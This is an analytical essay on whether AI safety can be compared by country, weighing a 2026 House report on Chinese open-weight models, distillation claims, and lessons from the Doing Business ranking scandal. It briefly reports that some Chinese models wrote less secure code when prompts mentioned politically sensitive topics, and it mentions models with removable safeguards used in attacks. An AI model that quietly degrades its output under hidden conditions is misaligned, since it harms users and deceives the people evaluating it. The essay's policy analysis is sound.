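The best argument against this approach is that a model's origin matters in ways tests can't show. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China say that Chinese models can differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A government could pressure a developer to hide a flaw that appears only under rare conditions, or to withdraw a model that foreign companies depend on. The committees' chairmen say that new Chinese licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting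 overseas access to its most advanced models.

These are legitimate reasons to consider origin, but refusal rates don't measure any of them, so averaging those rates by country won't help. How much each reason matters also depends on how the buyer uses the model. According to IANS, the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if a company hosts the model on American servers. A licence change is a bigger problem for a company that needs future versions than for one that is satisfied with the weights it has.

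Buyers may not know a model's origin. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny, this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A buyer who relied on the company's nationality would have counted Composer 2 as American. One of the chairmen's 12 recommendations, a standard for recording where models come from, would be useful whichever country the buyer was worried about.

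### The House report on Chinese models

The chairmen's report of November 20, 2026, is one of the most detailed recent uses of a national claim about AI. Over seven months, the two committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, received classified briefings, and met with agencies, companies and researchers. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists the inquiry's subjects as the models' origin, data and training, how companies acquire them, and American strategy for open-weight models, but doesn't include a comparison of the safety of American and Chinese models.

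The report makes several claims, and each needs a different rule:

| Claim | Rule it needs | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| American companies widely use Chinese models | Share of use | Three companies, and 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository of open models |
| Chinese developers copied American models | Share of firms | An assessment by US agencies that six leading developers did so |
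| Chinese open models enable serious attacks | Weakest link among capable models | One Zhipu model, and an attack on South Korean banks |
| Agencies and their contractors should not use Chinese models | A defect that every Chinese model shares, or a bar that even the best one fails | Ties to the Chinese state, and security tests of some models |

The evidence fits the first claim reasonably well, although the committees describe the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive", and downloads don't measure continuing use. The second claim concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. A count of firms is the right kind of evidence for this claim, but readers also need to know how many developers the agencies examined.

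The third claim is a proper weakest-link argument because one very capable model with removable safeguards is enough to support it, whatever the average Chinese model is like. The chairmen add a recent case in which, according to public reports, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A single incident can show that such an attack is possible, but not that attackers succeed more often with Chinese models than with American ones.

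The same argument creates a problem for one of the chairmen's own recommendations, that the United States build open-weight models that can compete with China's. If this succeeded and an American model became the most capable one that anyone can download, that model would be the weakest link. The chairmen could reasonably reply that they are mainly worried about dependence on China, which American open models would reduce. But dependence and misuse are separate problems, and a policy that helps with one can make the other worse.

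The fourth claim needs the most evidence. The recommendations reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. A ban covers a country's best model as well as its worst, so if it is based on test results, even the best Chinese model would have to fail a standard that the permitted models pass. CAISI's tests don't show such a failure for every kind of risk, since no public hijacking attack succeeded against GLM-5.2.

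If the grounds are that Chinese developers answer to Beijing, the country is the right unit and no averaging is necessary. The evidence then has to show that the state's influence reaches a model that an American company downloads and runs itself. Bot Mutiny mentions one relevant finding in the report, that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt referred to politically sensitive topics. That is worrying, but an agency can test each model for it, and the proposed ban's narrow waiver process could be used to do so.

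Another recommendation is to evaluate Chinese models systematically. That would be valuable, provided that evaluators ran the same tests on American models. Otherwise the programme would produce a long list of flaws in Chinese models and no way to tell whether those flaws are unusual.

The chairmen unhelpfully stated a conclusion on the day they opened the inquiry. They said in the House Select Committee on China's April press release, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), that the two companies' decisions to build on Chinese models "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day".

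### Would safety rules hand China the lead?

A common argument in American politics is that strict safety rules would let China overtake the United States. This claim is about capability, so testing it requires comparing each country's best model, not the average of its models. It also requires an estimate of how much the rules would slow American developers, and that estimate is often missing.

Epoch AI puts the average American lead at seven months. A rule that delayed American releases once by a month would reduce it to six. A rule that permanently slowed American progress by 10 percent would reduce the lead by 0.1 months every month, so China would catch up in 70 months, or in 40 if the lead were four months (own arithmetic). Rules that halved the pace of American progress would end the seven-month lead in 14 months, so the argument is much stronger against severe restrictions than against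 mild ones.

These figures assume that Chinese progress wouldn't change. The House chairmen say that much of it rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, slower American progress would slow China too. If half of Chinese progress depended on American models, China would take 140 months to close the seven-month gap after a 10 percent slowdown in American progress. Someone who argues both that China copies American models and that slowing down would give China the lead needs to explain how the two claims are consistent.

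The chairmen also write that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They cite Zhipu's model, which matched an American model that its developer had, five months earlier, considered too dangerous for general release. That suggests a lag of about five months on one skill, only slightly less than six. Their stronger argument is that anyone can download the Chinese model, while the American developer had kept its model from general release.

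Many people who make the argument also believe that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one. To assess that belief, the relevant safety record is that of whichever Chinese developer would be in the lead. An average of all Chinese firms could make that developer look safer or less safe than it is, especially if FLI doesn't grade it.

The response in Chinese state media has concerned politics and money more than safety. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts, not officials, who called the House inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. No aggregation rule can test a claim about motives, and bad motives wouldn't make the committees' evidence wrong. Analysts can test the claim about costs by weighting each use of a Chinese model by what it would cost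 to replace. DoorDash's answers to the committees suggest that these costs vary greatly. The company said that replacing one embedded model could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

### The dispute over composite rankings

The Chinese government has objected much more directly to the country ranking in the World Bank's *Doing Business*. The report was published from 2003 until 2021 and covered how easy regulations made it to run a company. It ranked countries for most of that time. The dispute over that ranking is the best available guide to the effects a prominent ranking of national AI safety might have.

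Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's development research group, called such rankings "mashup indices", meaning composite indices whose producers can choose the indicators and weights almost freely, limited only by the available data. Gross domestic product is also a composite, but economic theory and market prices largely determine how to add up its parts. An analyst has no comparable basis for weighting a whistleblower policy against jailbreak resistance, so an index of national AI safety would also be a mashup index.

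One of Ravallion's main criticisms is that these indices contain unexamined trade-offs. He calculated that the 2010 Human Development Index implicitly valued an extra year of life at about $0.50 in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. This was an unintended result of multiplying income, education and life expectancy together. FLI's index also contains a trade-off that few people worried about dangerous models would accept. Because its six domains have equal weights, a firm could let its risk assessment slip from a C to a D and keep its overall score by improving its information sharing from a D to a C.

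He also found that two versions of an index can be highly correlated and still lead to different decisions. The World Bank allocates low-interest loans partly by a score for countries' policies and institutions, with extra weight on governance. That score correlates at 0.96 with an equally weighted version. Yet switching from equal weights to the World Bank's weights would change the allocations of 31 of 77 countries by at least 20 percent, because the lending formula magnifies small differences. Similarly, if a procurement ban depended on a safety score, a small change in the score's weights could determine whether a model close to the cut-off was banned.

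Ravallion doubted that composite indices add much to a "dashboard" that shows the components separately, though he didn't want to abolish the indices. Someone deciding what to fix needs the components anyway.

Defenders of rankings argue that a dashboard doesn't make anyone act. World Bank staff wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) presents a good deal of evidence that rankings do motivate governments. More than 50 countries set up committees that used the *Doing Business* indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with committees made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They rose 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell 13. Governments that set up a committee may have been keener on reform to begin with, so the ranking probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

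One result from Doshi and colleagues supports both sides. Countries with committees gained about 1.03 places per reform, while the others gained about 0.55. The committees seem to have been good at choosing reforms that raised a country's rank. That is useful if the index measures the right things, but the paper also cites research showing that the index's measures of formal rules were largely unrelated to how long firms actually waited for permits.

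Governments, in turn, put pressure on the people who make the index. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China fell from 78th to 85th. According to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), the data showed substantial progress in China, but several countries close to it had improved more. The Chinese government had complained that its earlier rank didn't reflect its progress. It had a point if progress is measured on a fixed scale, but the Bank's draft was correct about China's position relative to other countries.

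Bank officials then looked for a calculation that would give China a better result. The ranking normally used a population-weighted average of Beijing and Shanghai. Verdict reports that staff tried including data from Hong Kong and Macau, or basing the score on China's best-performing city. Paul Romer, who was the Bank's chief economist at the time, adds in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that officials discussed combining China's data with Taiwan's. Anyone comparing national AI also has to decide what belongs to the country and whether to summarise it by its average or its best part. The Bank eventually published the report with China ranked 78th.

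The World Bank (2021) discontinued *Doing Business* after investigating irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, regretted the loss because the detailed data had let readers find where they disagreed with a score. But publishing the method had not prevented the manipulation. Preventing it would have required publishing enough data for outsiders to recalculate the ranking and prohibiting changes to the method after seeing the results.

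The defence of rankings is weaker for national AI safety than for business regulation. *Doing Business* scored laws and procedures that governments could change themselves. A national AI safety score mostly reflects decisions by companies, and no company is responsible for its country's average. Scores for individual firms put pressure on the people who can act on them, so a ranking of firms already provides most of the benefit. Adding a national ranking would mainly give governments a reason to argue about which firms count.

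### What a national claim should report

Politicians and journalists will go on comparing countries, and a few details would let readers judge such a claim for themselves:

- The units, meaning whether the claim counts firms, models or uses, and how it assigns them to a country.
- The coverage, including which leading developers are missing and what the analyst did about missing evidence.
- The weights on firms and on indicators, with the reason for choosing them.
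- The result under a second rule that suits a different policy question.
- The range of results when the analyst leaves out each firm in turn.

All of this fits in a short paragraph, such as this one for FLI's July 2026 grades: "With Google DeepMind counted as American and firms and domains weighted equally, five American developers averaged 1.78 on FLI's 4.3-point scale, and three Chinese developers averaged 0.74. At least six other leading Chinese developers have no grade, and FLI's reviewers used their own judgment where evidence was missing. The American lead is 1.04 between the means, which describe typical conduct, and 0.18 between each country's weakest firm, which matters more for misuse. Leaving out any one firm puts the lead between the means at 0.83 to 1.33."
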